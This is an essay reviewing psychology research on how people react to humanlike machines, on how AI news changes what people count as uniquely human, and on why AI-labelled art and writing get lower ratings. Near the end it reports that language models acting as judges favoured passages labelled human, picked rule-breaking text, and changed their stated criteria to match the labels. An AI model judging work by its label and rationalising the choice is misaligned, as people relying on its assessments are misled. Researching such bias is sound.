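In *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, MacDorman and Entezari (2015) asked students at an American university to fill in questionnaires on nine traits. One trait was how different they thought humans were from robots, measured by an 11-item index with statements like "Human beings are fundamentally different from robots". Then 489 of the students rated videos of a robot vacuum cleaner, a humanoid, three androids and a human being.

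Students who saw humans as more distinct from robots found the androids eerier (a correlation of 0.28) and less warm (-0.37), as the distinctiveness explanation predicts. But a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in eeriness, and other traits correlated with eeriness as strongly or more strongly. The correlation was 0.34 for sensitivity to reminders that humans are animals, such as corpses and severed hands. It was highest, at 0.41, for discomfort with the idea of robots having emotions, although one of the statements used to measure that discomfort was about feeling relaxed when talking with robots, which is close to measuring eeriness itself.

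MacDorman and Entezari then put five of the traits into one statistical model. Belief in human uniqueness no longer reliably predicted eeriness (p = 0.066), but it still predicted lower warmth. Sensitivity to animal reminders still predicted eeriness. MacDorman and Entezari suggest that people learn to feel cold towards androids from cultural ideas about human uniqueness, and that eeriness comes from older systems of fear and disgust.

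The choice of androids probably favored that conclusion. Two of the three had open heads with exposed wires, and one item on the animal-reminder scale is about how upsetting it would be to watch someone take out a glass eye. People who dislike one will tend to dislike the other, and no theory of the uncanny valley is needed to explain that. The eeriest android, Jules, had an open skull and lips that were out of step with its voice, and it told its creator that it would feel the pain of missing him, so all three explanations could account for its eeriness.

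The index is also limited because it measures the belief that humans and robots differ, not the feeling that the difference is disappearing. A person can be sure that humans are unique and, for that reason, feel no threat from an android.

Ratajczyk found a more specific pattern among 94 people who met four characters in a virtual café. People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found the most uncanny character, a moderately humanlike one, eerier, but not the other three. This fits a threat at the boundary between humans and machines better than a general dislike of robots. However, it is only one association out of four, and Ratajczyk did not manipulate the belief. These two studies establish at most that the belief and the eeriness are associated for some androids.

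### Voice assistants and chatbots

Gray and Wegner expected that even a chatbot might be unnerving if it conveyed emotions well enough. The supercomputer in their study is a useful comparison because participants knew it only through text, although they read about it and did not talk to it.

Zhao, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Does the Uncanny Valley Effect Exist When Voice Assistants Have Minds*, tested voice assistants that varied in agency, experience and appearance. Experience affected how eerie the assistants seemed, but agency had no overall effect, as Gray and Wegner's theory predicts. A humanlike appearance made the assistants eerier but also more attractive. The experiment had only 34 participants. Every assistant also had a humanlike or machinelike appearance, so the results don't show how people react to a system that exists only as text.

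Machines described in text can seem eerie for reasons other than apparent feelings. *Mind reading machines* reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 people, in which robots described as able to detect thoughts were eerier than robots described as able to detect emotions. Neither ability requires the robot to feel anything, and a machine that can detect thoughts is an obvious threat to privacy. Researchers would need to check what people fear a chatbot might do to them before attributing its eeriness to its apparent feelings.

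People's reactions to chatbots over time could help separate the first two explanations. If the unease comes from violated expectations, it should fade as people get used to software that talks about its feelings. If it comes from a threat to human distinctiveness, familiarity alone shouldn't remove it, and more capable chatbots could make it worse. Testing this would require following the same people for months or years.

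### Whether unease changes beliefs about consciousness

These experiments show how people feel about machines, and in most of them unease is the supposed effect of attributing a mind to the machine. Yam and colleagues (2021) likewise propose that making robots seem less able to feel should make them less unnerving. None of the experiments shows that eeriness changes people's beliefs about whether a machine is conscious.

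For eeriness to bias judgments about AI minds, it would have to affect how much feeling people attribute to machines, not just result from it. An uneasy person might deny that a machine can feel in order to keep the boundary between humans and machines clear. In Gray and Wegner's first experiment, people who felt more uneasy attributed more experience to the robot, the opposite of what such denial would produce. But the correlation can't rule out denial, because the researchers asked about both at a single moment, and people might attribute feelings, become uneasy and only then start to resist the idea.

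MacDorman and Entezari's data come closest to showing denial. Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness rated the androids as less human (a correlation of -0.35) and less competent (-0.19). A wish to protect human uniqueness could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that androids are very unlike people. The researchers didn't ask whether the androids were conscious, and the correlations are with the students' prior beliefs, not with how eerie they found the androids.

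*It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) distinguishes mind perception, which is an impression, from mind ascription, which is a considered belief. Someone can get a strong impression that a robot is in pain and still conclude that it isn't. A rating taken seconds after a 12-second film may mostly capture the impression, whereas in surveys on AI consciousness, people are asked for their conclusion.

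A direct test would have to make people uneasy without telling them anything new about the machine. Researchers could play unsettling music to half of the participants, show everyone the same conversation with a chatbot, and then ask whether the chatbot has feelings. If the two groups answered differently, unease unrelated to the chatbot would have changed what people believed about it.

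## Changing the definition of being human after reading about AI

People can also preserve a sense of difference from machines by changing their idea of what a human is. Someone who takes pride in human reasoning, and then watches a program beat the best players of the board game Go, can't leave the human group and has little hope that humans will regain the lead. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes social creativity the most workable response, as it was for the hut-building children in Tajfel and Turner's example. People can decide that traits machines lack, such as love, matter more to being human, or that traits machines share, such as logic, matter less. Researchers have found both responses, but rarely in the same study.

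### An article about AI and an article about trees

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, became interested in how people talked about AlphaGo, the program that beat the top Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they thought people sounded defensive and soon started talking about what AI couldn't yet do. In 2023 they published five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, on whether news about AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human.

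The researchers started with 20 traits. They expected people to see ten of them as shared with AI, including using language, using logic, communicating, remembering things and recognising faces. They expected the other ten to be seen as distinctive to humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs, having a personality and feeling love. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each trait. People rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared traits and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

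About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. They had also expected the AI article to make the shared traits seem less essential, but it didn't. Santoro told Simmons that people did not treat logic as less central to human nature just because humans were no longer the best at it.

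The effect could be statistically reliable and still be small, because an experiment with 400 people in each group will usually detect a shift as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

The later studies tested other explanations. One tested whether the effect comes from treating any nonhuman thing as if it were human, rather than from AI in particular. Another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, a brief mention of advances in AI was enough to produce the effect, without an article. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that some of the comparison groups read nothing, so the result doesn't depend on comparing AI with trees.

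These controls show that news about AI causes the shift, but not that people feel threatened. An article about AI leads readers to compare people with machines, and love and humour come to mind as obvious differences. Readers might then rate love as more essential simply because they have just noticed that it sets humans apart. This is closer to what Ferrari and colleagues call reflective distinctiveness than to threat. People defending human distinctiveness would also have a reason to play down logic and memory, but participants didn't do that.

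The list of traits also makes the results harder to interpret, because most of the distinctive traits concern feelings, character and relationships, while most of the shared ones concern thinking and perceiving. After reading about technology, people may value warmth more for reasons unrelated to whether machines have it. A list that included some emotional traits people attribute to machines, and some intellectual traits they don't, would help to separate this explanation from one based on distinctiveness.

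The studies took place in the months before ChatGPT made large language models widely known. At that time, "having a personality" and "having a sense of humour" were safe choices for a list of distinctively human attributes, but people who now chat with these models every day might classify them differently. Santoro and Monin ask whether regular users still feel threatened by advances in AI, or whether people will eventually get used to them and stop changing their idea of what a human is.

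### Valuing what machines seem to lack

Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, had already found something similar after a program defeated a human Go champion. In a preliminary study, the defeat threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. The researchers then reminded some people of the comparison between humans and machines. These people were more likely than a control group to see alternative traits, such as emotional responsiveness, as uniquely human and to think humans surpass machines in them. In a final study, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened traits also valued the alternative traits more.

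That last result links the change in values to a sense of lost distinctiveness, which the AI Effect alone doesn't do. The earlier results are about abilities, such as whether humans are better than machines at responding to emotions. A person can judge that without saying how much those abilities matter.

*Unity without uniformity* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the question about getting used to AI. The researchers first ran two rounds of surveys to find out which mental capacities people thought humans and generative AI shared. When they then drew attention to generative AI, people put more emphasis on the capacities that still distinguished humans. So the response still occurred after ChatGPT arrived, but we can't tell from this whether it had weakened, because the studies used different materials and lists of traits.

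Zhou and colleagues also found a stronger response among people higher in anthropocentrism, the belief that humans have a special, central place in the world. The threat account predicts this, but Ferrari and colleagues found no such difference in their small student sample. Anthropocentric people might also react more strongly without feeling threatened, because differences between humans and machines come to mind more easily for them.

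In their final study, Zhou and colleagues gave people scenarios for both social creativity and social competition, which means trying to beat a rival group directly. People still used social creativity when they could also compete.

### Whether agency matters less

Xu and colleagues found the decline that Santoro and Monin had expected. In their first experiment, they split 240 Chinese adults into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency and scored highly on a test of it. Another read that robotics was in its infancy, with a Roomba vacuum cleaner and the robot dog Spot as examples. The third read nothing.

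Everyone then rated whether each of seven agency capacities, including planning, communication and thought, was "more essential for humans versus robots", from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 after the high-agency text, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 after the low-agency text. The high-agency group's average was reliably lower than the other two, by about half a standard deviation, but the control and low-agency groups did not reliably differ. All three averages were above the midpoint of 4, so each group still rated agency as more essential for humans on average.

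The second experiment compared the two texts again, with 350 people, and added a measure of distinctiveness threat based on the one from the Italian photograph studies. Threat averaged 5.10 after the high-agency text and 4.09 after the low-agency one. Participants rated agency as less important to humanity after the high-agency text, with an average of 4.85 compared with 5.27. Their ratings of experience's importance hardly differed, at 6.12 and 6.19, though scores so near the top of the scale had little room to rise.

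The mediation analysis supports only a small role for threat. Xu and colleagues estimate that each extra point of threat went with a 0.08-point drop in the importance of agency. The high-agency text raised threat by about one point, so threat accounts for about 0.08 of the total 0.42-point drop, or a fifth.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to manipulate the threat itself. All 330 participants read about advances in robotic agency. Half then read that robots' behaviour is enough to show that they have agency similar to humans'. The other half read that it isn't enough, because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different. The difference between the groups in threat (5.66 against 4.02) was larger than in the second experiment, but the difference in agency's importance (4.63 against 4.84, p = 0.034) was smaller. The importance of experience again did not change reliably.

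A simpler explanation is that people were answering the question literally. They rated whether a capacity was more essential for humans *or for robots*. Suppose someone believes that planning is essential to being human and then learns that modern robots plan very well. They may decide that planning is essential to robots too and choose a number closer to the middle, without changing their opinion of humans or feeling threatened.

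This explanation also applies to the third experiment, in which one group read that robots have humanlike agency and the other read that they don't. The texts changed how threatened people felt, but they also changed the information that someone who took the question literally would use to answer it.

The low-agency text made no reliable difference to how important participants thought agency was to being human. This seems to favour Xu and colleagues, who infer that people redefine humanity only when someone emphasises how capable robots are. If people were simply updating their view of robots, the low-agency text should have raised agency's importance. But the results also fit a steady decline in agency's importance as people rate robots' agency higher. Participants rated robots' agency at 3.06 after the low-agency text, 4.41 in the control group and 5.18 after the high-agency text. If agency's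 importance fell in proportion as those ratings rose, it should have scored about 4.85 in the control group. It scored 5.01, and with 80 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five.

Santoro and Monin's results also favour the literal reading. They asked how essential each trait is to being human, without mentioning robots in the question, and found no decline in ratings of the traits people share with AI. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that earlier studies used abilities people have long attributed to machines, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, which may never have seemed important to being human. That could be part of the explanation, but Santoro and Monin's list also included communicating and remembering things, which are among the agency capacities in Gray and colleagues' work.

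Researchers could settle much of this by asking separately how essential planning is to being human and how essential it is to being a robot. If reading about AI changed only the answer about robots, people would not have redefined being human. Until researchers ask both questions, Santoro and Monin's finding that people rate traits machines seem to lack as more essential to being human is better supported than Xu and colleagues' finding that people rate traits machines seem to share as less essential.

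### People's views of their own minds

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own capacity to act and to feel, and how far these capacities are unique to humans. Participants gave these ratings before and after reading examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. The sample was 133 people with an average age of 40, according to a summary of the same title by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist.

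Participants' ratings of their own agency and experience went up, while their ratings of how uniquely human these capacities are went down. For agency, the drop looks like ordinary learning, since people had just seen a machine do something that seems to require thought. It's less obvious why a machine's answers to difficult questions should make experience seem less uniquely human, unless people take fluent language as a sign of feeling.

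The rise in self-ratings looks more defensive, because people learn nothing new about their own capacity to feel by reading ChatGPT's answers. pilyoung suggests that people may protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves. But a change in how people use the scale would produce the same result. After considering a machine that might score 2 out of 7 for feeling, someone may decide their own 5 should have been a 6. Ratings can also drift when people answer the same questions twice in a few minutes. A comparison group that read something unrelated in between would show how much.

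The results don't fit easily with those of Cha and colleagues, whose participants saw emotional responsiveness as more uniquely human after a comparison with machines. The type of comparison may matter. When a program wins at Go, people can still see feelings as uniquely human because the game doesn't test them, but this is harder when a program answers in fluent sentences.

### When humanlike machines make people seem less human

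Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that humanlike machines can make other people seem less human. If people responded to such machines mainly by defending human distinctiveness, we would expect the opposite effect.

The proposed explanation is what psychologists call assimilation, a by-product of how people compare things. When a machine seems to understand and express emotions, people see it as having something like a human mind, although much less of one than a person has. Machines and humans then seem more alike, so people think slightly more of the machine and slightly less of humans. Similarly, thinking about a politician involved in a scandal makes people trust politicians in general less. Assimilation doesn't require anyone to feel threatened or to want a particular answer.

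Each of their five studies compared a machine that seemed more socially and emotionally capable with one that seemed less so.

| Study | People | More emotional machine against less emotional machine | Measure | More emotional | Less emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | A robot dancing or doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 2, ordinary senses | 451 for both versions | The same videos | Dehumanization of people in general (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
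| 2, superhuman senses | as above | The same videos | Dehumanization of people in general (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 651 for all three programs | A therapy program or a survey analyser | Dehumanization of people in general (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 280 | An article on AI's emotional abilities or on their limits | Humanness of a random stranger (0–100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 331 | A virtual assistant that adapts its tone or one that summarises customer details | Humanness of a call centre worker (0–100) | 83.7 | 88.3 |

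The harsh working conditions in the first study included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Both groups mostly opposed these ideas, but people who had watched the robot dance opposed them less.

The last two studies also gave people choices with real consequences. In the fourth, people who entered a prize draw chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses. Of those who had read that AI was emotionally capable, 65% chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of those who had read about AI's limits. In the fifth, people could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. Of those who had read about the assistant that adapts its tone, 37% donated, compared with 50% of the others.

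Kim and McGill's fourth study had no neutral group, so it is hard to tell which article caused the difference. People in the "limits" group read that AI lacks the "intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed to connect with people. This praise for humans could have raised their opinion of strangers and their sympathy for warehouse workers. The third study is better evidence that emotional machines lower people's opinion of humans, because the survey analyser was a fairly neutral comparison, but its effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

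Two conditions removed or reversed the effect. In the third study, another group read about a program that makes complex medical diagnoses but doesn't respond to emotions. People thought this program had more agency than the survey analyser, but not more experience. Its intelligence alone was not enough to make them dehumanize others more than the control group did (2.92 against 2.86).

The effect reversed in the second study when some people also read that the robot could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray. With these extra senses, the dancing robot made people in general seem *more* human than the parkour robot did. Kim and McGill argue that a machine with X-ray vision is too unlike a person for people to group it with humans, so they contrast humans with it instead. In a separate test, the extra senses did not change how much mind people saw in the robot, so seeing less mind in it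 probably didn't cause the reversal.

The reversal could also be a response to threat. In the video experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, the most threatening robot both looked human and outperformed humans. A robot that dances expressively and has superhuman sight is a similar combination, and people might react by insisting on how human other people are. Kim and McGill measured threat, partly with the statement that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence", which also appears in the Italian damage scale. Accounting for threat and the robot's perceived sophistication slightly weakened the reversal but didn't remove it. This favours Kim and McGill's explanation, although a short questionnaire may not capture all the threat people feel.

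Kim and McGill deliberately excluded androids, and they acknowledge that lifelike robots might threaten people enough to make them attribute more humanness to one another. If so, their finding would apply only to machines without a convincing human face, such as chatbots and voice assistants.

Their results don't strictly contradict the AI Effect, because people can believe that warmth is essential to being human and also that the average stranger has little of it. But it would be odd for someone to defend human distinctiveness by placing more importance on warmth while coming to see people as colder.

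### When a new definition distorts a judgment

After reading about AI, someone may decide that love matters more to being human than logic does. This isn't a mistake, because no fact about people or machines contradicts it, and the change may even be reasonable. Monin points out that people named language, reason and logic as their defining traits when they compared themselves with animals. They can consistently name different traits when they compare themselves with machines.

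The beliefs that Cha and colleagues measured in their first three studies, by contrast, could be false. People who say that emotional responsiveness is uniquely human, or that humans are better at it than machines, are making claims about machines. A reminder that a program can win at Go contains almost no information about how well machines respond to emotions. If it changes people's answers, that is a sign of bias, though the reminder may have made people think harder about machines and come closer to the truth.

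A change in values can also lead to a factual error when one word has two meanings. Monin describes people responding to each advance in AI by saying that it isn't "real intelligence", only mimicry and pattern matching. People are free to reserve the word "intelligence" for minds that feel, and researchers sometimes have good reasons to revise their tests of intelligence. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the new definition that the program can't do the work. For example, a manager's decision that real understanding requires emotion doesn't show whether a chatbot can draft a sound contract.

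Xu and colleagues' data show little sign of this mistake. Compared with people who read about simple robots, those who read about highly capable ones rated agency as less essential to humans, but they also rated the robots' agency about two points higher. They weren't redefining humanity to deny what the robots could do. This is weak reassurance, because they had just read a text praising the robots' agency and may have been repeating it. It does fit with how social creativity should work, since people who no longer care about having more agency than robots have less need to understate the robots' agency.

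The clearest distortion in these studies is in beliefs about people. Learning that a virtual assistant can adapt its tone is no reason to think a call centre worker is less human, or that the worker's mental health matters less. Kim and McGill's participants still shifted toward these views, and the measured threat explains little of the shift.

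## Rating the same work lower when a machine is said to have made it

A good painting by a machine is awkward for anyone who believes that creativity sets humans apart. They can change their idea of what makes humans special, or they can decide that the painting isn't very good. Researchers look for the second response by measuring the label effect, which is how much people's ratings of a work change when they are told that a machine made it instead of a person. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews label effects for paintings, music and news headlines. It also reviews several explanations that don't involve threat. People may value the effort behind a work, its connection to a maker, or the maker's capacity to feel.

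### Separating the label from the work

*Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for a penalty on AI work comes from comparing work by people with work by programs, all correctly labelled. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the label, because the works differ too. A better design shows each work under both labels. In this invented example, readers rate two stories from 1 to 7.

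| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Story by a person | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Story by a program | 5.0 | 4.6 |

A study with only correct labels would compare 5.6 for the human story with 4.6 for the AI story, a gap of one point. The table shows that 0.4 of this gap comes from the label, because the "AI" label lowers the rating of either story by that amount. The other 0.6 comes from the stories, because the human story scores that much higher when both have the same label.

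The effect of the label and a difference in quality can also cancel out. If the program's story scored 0.4 points higher than the person's under either label, it would score 6.0 as "human" and 5.6 as "AI". With correct labels, both stories would score 5.6, and readers would seem to have no preference.

Haverals and Martin (2025) found a similar effect in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They tested 556 people with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in many styles. Participants saw pairs of passages, one from the English translation of Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that better matched a named style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The label effect is the difference between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points. If the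 study had tested only correct labels, the results would have suggested that people had no clear preference.

Some of the 13.7 points may reflect Queneau's reputation, because the human label gave his name. Haverals and Martin later tried plainer labels, but only with AI judges.

Most researchers use half of the crossed design and show a single text or picture under two labels. This measures the label effect for that work, but not whether people write better than machines.

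### Paintings and the belief that only humans create

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on art with 1,708 people in total. Participants liked the same artwork less when its label said that AI had made it. Millet and colleagues attribute this to the label making the work seem less creative, which in turn reduces the awe people feel. The effects were larger among people who believe that creativity is uniquely human.

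Millet and colleagues argue that people rate AI art lower to protect their belief that only humans can be creative. The effect is larger among people who hold this belief, which fits the argument, but it would also be larger among them if nobody felt threatened. Someone who sincerely thinks that only humans can be creative has to conclude that a machine's painting isn't creative, even if the painting doesn't bother them.

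Lower ratings of qualities unrelated to that belief would suggest bias more strongly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, asked 60 people in China to rate 80 paintings, all made with AI tools. Half were labeled "Created by AI" and half carried an invented human name. Participants rated the supposedly human paintings as more creative, but also as more refined. A separate group that saw the paintings without labels had found no such differences between the two sets. However, each participant saw both labels 40 times, which made the comparison obvious and may have widened the gap in ratings.

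### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, with 16 preregistered experiments run on 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In a typical experiment, Americans read a poem or short story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that an AI model had written it and others that a person had.

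The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, according to *The authenticity penalty* (2026), a summary for publishers. The average effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who believed a person wrote the text would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

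Raj and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. The table shows what they varied and how many participants remained in each experiment after exclusions.

| What the researchers varied | People | Change in the label effect |
|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | 1,342; 2,753 | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose, with positive, negative or neutral emotion | 2,755 | No reliable change |
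| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 2,739; 3,510 | Smaller for aliens in the first experiment, but not in the second |
| Instructions to judge artistry or objective quality | 3,590 | No reliable change |
| An article on AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | 1,526 | No reliable change |
| Factual information about the author | 1,799 | No reliable change |
| Humanizing details about the AI, such as a name and gender | 1,799; 864; 909; 908; 1,280 | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in four |
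| A person and an AI working together | 1,799; 856; 665; 1,572 | About the same drop as for AI alone |

The last collaboration experiment used prize-winning short stories by human writers instead of ChatGPT's work. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label saying that a person had used AI lowered it by 0.390, so clumsy AI prose can't explain the drop. In the two experiments that tested for mixed feelings, the AI label lowered people's ratings without making their feelings more mixed.

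All of these remedies keep the label, whereas blinding hides the author. Raj also stressed, in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments don't measure how good AI writing is, because the text stayed the same.

Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to lower perceived authenticity. In their combined analysis, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.327 points, and perceived authenticity accounted for 0.292 of those points, or nearly 90%. That share may reflect the questions asked more than the cause of the drop, because being told that a machine wrote a story is already a reason to call it inauthentic, so the authenticity rating partly repeats the label.

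In individual experiments, several other ratings explained the drop as well as authenticity did. In one, perceived effort, humanness, meaningfulness, emotional response and authenticity could each account for the entire drop. They can't all be the sole cause, so readers may have formed one overall impression and expressed it in every answer. Raj and colleagues favor authenticity because it accounted for the drop in every experiment that measured it, and because it still predicted ratings after they controlled for the other measures.

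### Which lower ratings are mistakes

People can reasonably care who made something. A poem about grief may matter to a reader because its author lost someone, and the same words from a program would not come from a loss. A reader who enjoys the program's version less is not making an error, and neither is a collector who prefers an original to a perfect copy. Judging identical words less skilful because a program wrote them is harder to defend.

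The measured outcomes can be sorted by whether the author's identity is relevant to them.

| Outcome | Is the author relevant? | Does a lower rating suggest bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity and effort | Yes, because they partly describe how someone made the work | Usually not |
| Enjoyment, liking, awe and worth | Yes, for people who care who made it | No, because these are preferences |
| Creativity | It depends on whether the word describes the work or the process | Unclear |
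| Quality, refinement, predictability and fit with a style | Barely, because people can examine the work itself | Probably |
| Persuasiveness | Only if the audience will know who made it | Yes, if the audience won't know |

Advertising slogans are an example of the last kind. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people rated the same slogans as less creative and less persuasive when the label credited AI instead of a marketing professional. Customers rarely learn who wrote a slogan, so the label should have little effect on whether it persuades them.

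Even lower quality ratings can be defended. Readers who don't trust their own judgment could use the author as a clue. The clue is useful only if AI writing is usually worse, and in Haverals and Martin's comparison without labels, people thought GPT-4 matched the styles slightly better than Queneau did. The defence is also weaker when people have already judged the work. *Beauty Is Human* cites research in which people rated an image without knowing its author, then lowered their rating after learning that AI had made it.

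But a lower quality score may not reflect a separate belief about skill. In Raj and colleagues' first experiment, ratings of quality and enjoyment correlated at 0.80, so someone who enjoyed a poem less may have lowered every score. In the five experiments that varied the content of the writing, the main test of the AI label found a significant drop in enjoyment every time but in quality only three times. The other quality results may have narrowly missed significance, so this doesn't prove that enjoyment fell further, but it does make the evidence for a biased view of skill weaker than the evidence for reduced enjoyment.

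One way to try to separate the two is to ask people to be objective. Raj and colleagues told some readers to judge objective quality and coherence, and the label effect was no smaller. But those readers still rated how appealing the text was, which is largely a preference. Zhang and colleagues report that the bias shrank when they replaced artistic criteria with objective scientific ones. If that result holds up, people may find it easier to ignore the author when a judgment has a clear standard.

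### Whether people act on their ratings

People give up nothing when they rate a story low. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether an AI label also affects what people will give up to keep reading. All 654 participants read the first part of a story that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

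The story broke off as a professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text, to read the ending. A randomly drawn price would determine whether they paid and read on, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. It changed what people offered by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work. Reading time fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In that group, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still didn't reliably change offers.

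I'm not sure that people complain about AI writing and then consume it anyway, because the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in offers. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an extra 4.8 cents. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should reduce offers by only about 1.3 cents. The reported p-value of 0.86 for the difference in offers implies a margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way, which is larger than the expected drop.

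Participants were also halfway through the story, and people will pay to find out how a mediocre story ends. The AI group was 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had spoken a particular line, so the label may have made them read less carefully. Raj and colleagues likewise found no reliable effect on whether 864 people would give up 10 cents to read another sample, but the plain AI label didn't reliably make the writing less appealing in that experiment either.

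### Whether threat causes the drop

If AI art threatens people's sense of being human, people who have just seen it should report feeling more threatened. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) tested this with 470 Americans in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*. Participants in two groups each saw one of three pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. One group believed a human artist called Mika J. Baker had made the picture, and the other believed AI had. A third group saw no picture.

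Appreciation of the picture averaged 4.93 out of 7 under the artist's name and 4.32 under the AI label, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Identity threat hardly varied, averaging 3.73 in the AI group, 3.75 in the artist group and 3.78 among people who saw no picture. The groups also didn't reliably differ in realistic threat, or in how much agency and experience they attributed to AI.

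A sample this size could have missed a rise in threat smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Malecki and colleagues also cite experiments by Gabbiadini and colleagues in which music and art attributed to AI did increase identity threat.

In the AI group, people who appreciated the picture less felt more realistic threat (a correlation of about -0.25), while appreciation had no reliable correlation with identity threat (-0.12). Participants rated the picture before they answered the threat questions, so if marking it down eased their sense of threat, the harshest critics should have felt the least threatened. A general dislike of AI would explain these results better than a successful defence against threat would.

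Raj and colleagues measured identity threat directly in two experiments, with 909 and 908 people. In both, authenticity mediated the label effect and identity threat did not. Two of the failed remedies also count against the threat explanation. If people were defending human distinctiveness, they should have judged more harshly after reading an article praising AI's emotional abilities, or when the AI was given a human name and gender. The article didn't make them harsher, and humanizing the AI did so in only one of five attempts.

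The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that inducing a sense of existential threat from AI increased the bias against AI-labelled paintings in an experiment with 120 people. Manipulating the threat is the right approach, but they describe it as a threat of losing control and being replaced, which could include fears about jobs. Alarming people about AI may also worsen their general opinion of it, and in the researchers' first study, people with less favourable attitudes to AI already showed a larger label effect.

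The evidence on fiction suggests that identity threat is not the main cause of the lower ratings. The evidence on visual art is mixed, and nobody has yet separated the effects of fearing the loss of human uniqueness from those of a broader hostility to AI.

### AI judges with a larger label effect

Haverals and Martin also gave the pairs of passages to 13 language models, which presumably have no human identity to protect. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The label effect, the difference between the last two figures, was 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. All 13 models favoured passages labelled as human, and the effect persisted when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In a second study, 14 models judged writing by all 14, and the label effect was 25.8 points.

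One exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e", so anyone can check whether a version follows the rule. The translation of Queneau does, while GPT-4's version breaks the rule nine times. The models chose the faulty version in 29% of runs when the label correctly credited AI, but in 64% when it credited a human. This meets the strictest standard for bias, because the right answer is known. People chose the faulty version less often when they thought a human had written it (18% against 39%), but with only about 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

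The models' explanations show that their criteria changed with the labels. When the labels were correct, one model praised the translation's heavy phonetic spelling as a "deep commitment" to the Cockney accent. When the labels were swapped, another called the translation "nearly incomprehensible". The models chose GPT-4's Cockney passage 23% of the time when it was labeled as GPT-4's and 90% of the time when it was labeled as human.

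The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. Only the models had to explain their choices, which could have changed what they chose. Haverals and Martin collected the data between April and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from human writing during training. If so, the models' bias doesn't explain why people have it, but it does show that a learned association between AI and poor writing can produce a large label effect without any feeling of threat. People may have picked up the same association from reviews, jokes and their own experience with bad chatbots.

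### From disliking the work to denying the ability

Enjoying a story less because AI wrote it is different from believing that AI can't write. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies that connect the second belief to identity threat. According to Wang, zero-sum beliefs, in which a gain for AI is a loss for humans and vice versa, make AI seem more threatening to human identity, and people respond by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior and when humans and AI shared the task, and weaker for dangerous tasks.

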